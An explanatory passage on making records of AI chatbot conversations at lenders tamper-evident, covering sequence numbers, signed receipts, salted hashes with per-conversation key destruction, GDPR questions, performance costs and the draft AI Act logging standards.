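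Sequence numbers help reveal missing records. The software gives each request a number before the model answers, so a missing record leaves a gap that the lender has to explain. If the software assigned numbers afterwards, the lender could discard an embarrassing answer first and leave no gap. Crashes and closed windows can also cause gaps, so the software should log failed requests too. Numbering can't reveal a second copy of the chatbot that runs without a log.

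Receipts let customers check the log themselves. With each answer, the lender's software could send a signed receipt containing the sequence number, the time and the hash. If the lender later denies that the conversation took place, the customer can use the receipt to prove that it did. If the lender produces a different text, only the customer's saved copy will match the receipt. For this to work, software on the customer's phone, preferably not written by the lender, has to check that the receipt's hash matches the text the customer saw.

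Most customers won't check their receipts, but a few may be enough to reveal missing records. If one in 100 customers checks and the lender omits 300 conversations at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one affected customer will notice. A lender that omits only one conversation has a 1% chance of being caught.

The software should send a receipt only after it has safely stored the record. Otherwise, a crash could leave a customer with a receipt for a record that no longer exists. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies this problem for records of decisions by AI policy software. Its system, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, reports whether each request's record has reached durable storage. But the system has no outside witnesses, so the operator could still show different people different versions of the log.

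A regulator can use test accounts to check whether records are accurate as well as complete. The testers save what appears on their screens, request the lender's records of the same conversations a month later, and compare the two word for word. The comparison would also reveal whether the lender stores the model's original text instead of the filtered version shown on screen. The results apply to real customers' records only if the lender can't recognise the test accounts.

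### Deleting the text without breaking the log

A record-keeper with a duty to delete conversations can keep their text out of the permanent log and store only a hash of each one there. Removing a conversation from a hash chain would break the chain, and nobody can remove anything published in a newspaper or on a blockchain.

An ordinary hash isn't safe enough, because chatbots often give similar answers to similar questions. Somebody with a list of 1,000 likely answers could hash them all and look for a match. The lender should generate a long random number for each conversation and hash the number and the text together, so that nobody can check a guess at the text without the number. The lender stores the number with the text and destroys both on the scheduled date, leaving only the hash in the log.

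Deleting every copy of a conversation can be difficult when some are in backups or on write-once disks. The lender can instead encrypt each conversation and its random number together, using a different key for each conversation. Destroying the key when the retention period ends makes every encrypted copy unreadable. One key for a whole month of conversations would be simpler to manage, but the lender couldn't then erase one conversation early, or keep one for a dispute, without special handling. Destroying a key works only if nobody has copied it and the encryption remains secure.

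After the deletion, the fingerprint still proves that a record existed at a certain place in the log by a certain time, and auditors can still use it to check that the rest of the log is intact. Nobody can use it to learn what the chatbot said. But if the lender included the random number on the customer's receipt and she kept her copy of the conversation, she can still prove that the copy is genuine. A customer who discovers after two years that the advice was bad would then have reliable evidence, even if the lender had deleted its record after six months. The log can't prove that the lender deleted the text, because the lender could have kept a copy elsewhere.

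Under the GDPR, the fingerprint is personal data for as long as the lender holds the text and the random number, since the lender can connect it to a customer. Its status afterwards is less certain. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one holder and not another, depending on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying the person. By that test, a fingerprint probably stops being personal data for the lender once it has destroyed the text, the number and any list connecting fingerprints to customers. France's data protection authority was more cautious in 2018. It said that destroying the data behind a fingerprint on a blockchain comes close to erasure, but didn't say that the two are legally equivalent.

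The rest of the log entry can make the customer easier to identify than the fingerprint does. An account number would identify her directly, and someone might match a time accurate to the millisecond to her phone company's records. The permanent log should leave out the account number and round the time.

### Recent systems and what they cost

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to AI. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) makes every piece of evidence the same small size, so it is easier to publish in an outside log. *Right to History* describes PunkGo, a system that records an AI agent's actions at the operating-system level.

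*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its software added about 44,600 events a second to a hash chain on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. This was 93 times slower than adding the events to a plain list in memory, but adding an item to a list takes almost no time. Running a model or fetching a document typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so a customer wouldn't notice the delay. A service with a billion exchanges a day averages about 11,600 a second, which one core could handle at that speed. In practice the service would need more cores, because traffic has peaks, long conversations take longer to hash, and waiting for each record to reach a disk adds time.

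The software that checks records can also contain mistakes. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a Merkle-tree system for connected devices. Its developers audited their code and found that it had counted some tampering twice, which produced accuracy scores above 100%. A less obvious error might have gone unnoticed, so a regulator should check a lender's log with software that the lender didn't supply.

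### Technical standards for AI logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events, but it doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises. If a company follows one, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

Two standards on logging are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European EN 18229-1, which relies on it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the AI Act's standards. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's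 *AI Act* (2025). The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

ISO/IEC's draft international standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), tells organisations to identify the measures needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of their logs. It says logging "can include" checks for tampering. Entries should have timestamps and, where technically feasible, appear in the order events happened. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technical association VDE, the draft leaves each organisation to decide who may read, write or delete logs.

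A company could probably satisfy that wording with passwords and restricted access, but these wouldn't stop a manager with editing permission from altering records. A regulator that wants evidence independent of the company would have to require it explicitly, for example by making deployers send a root to an outside witness every hour.
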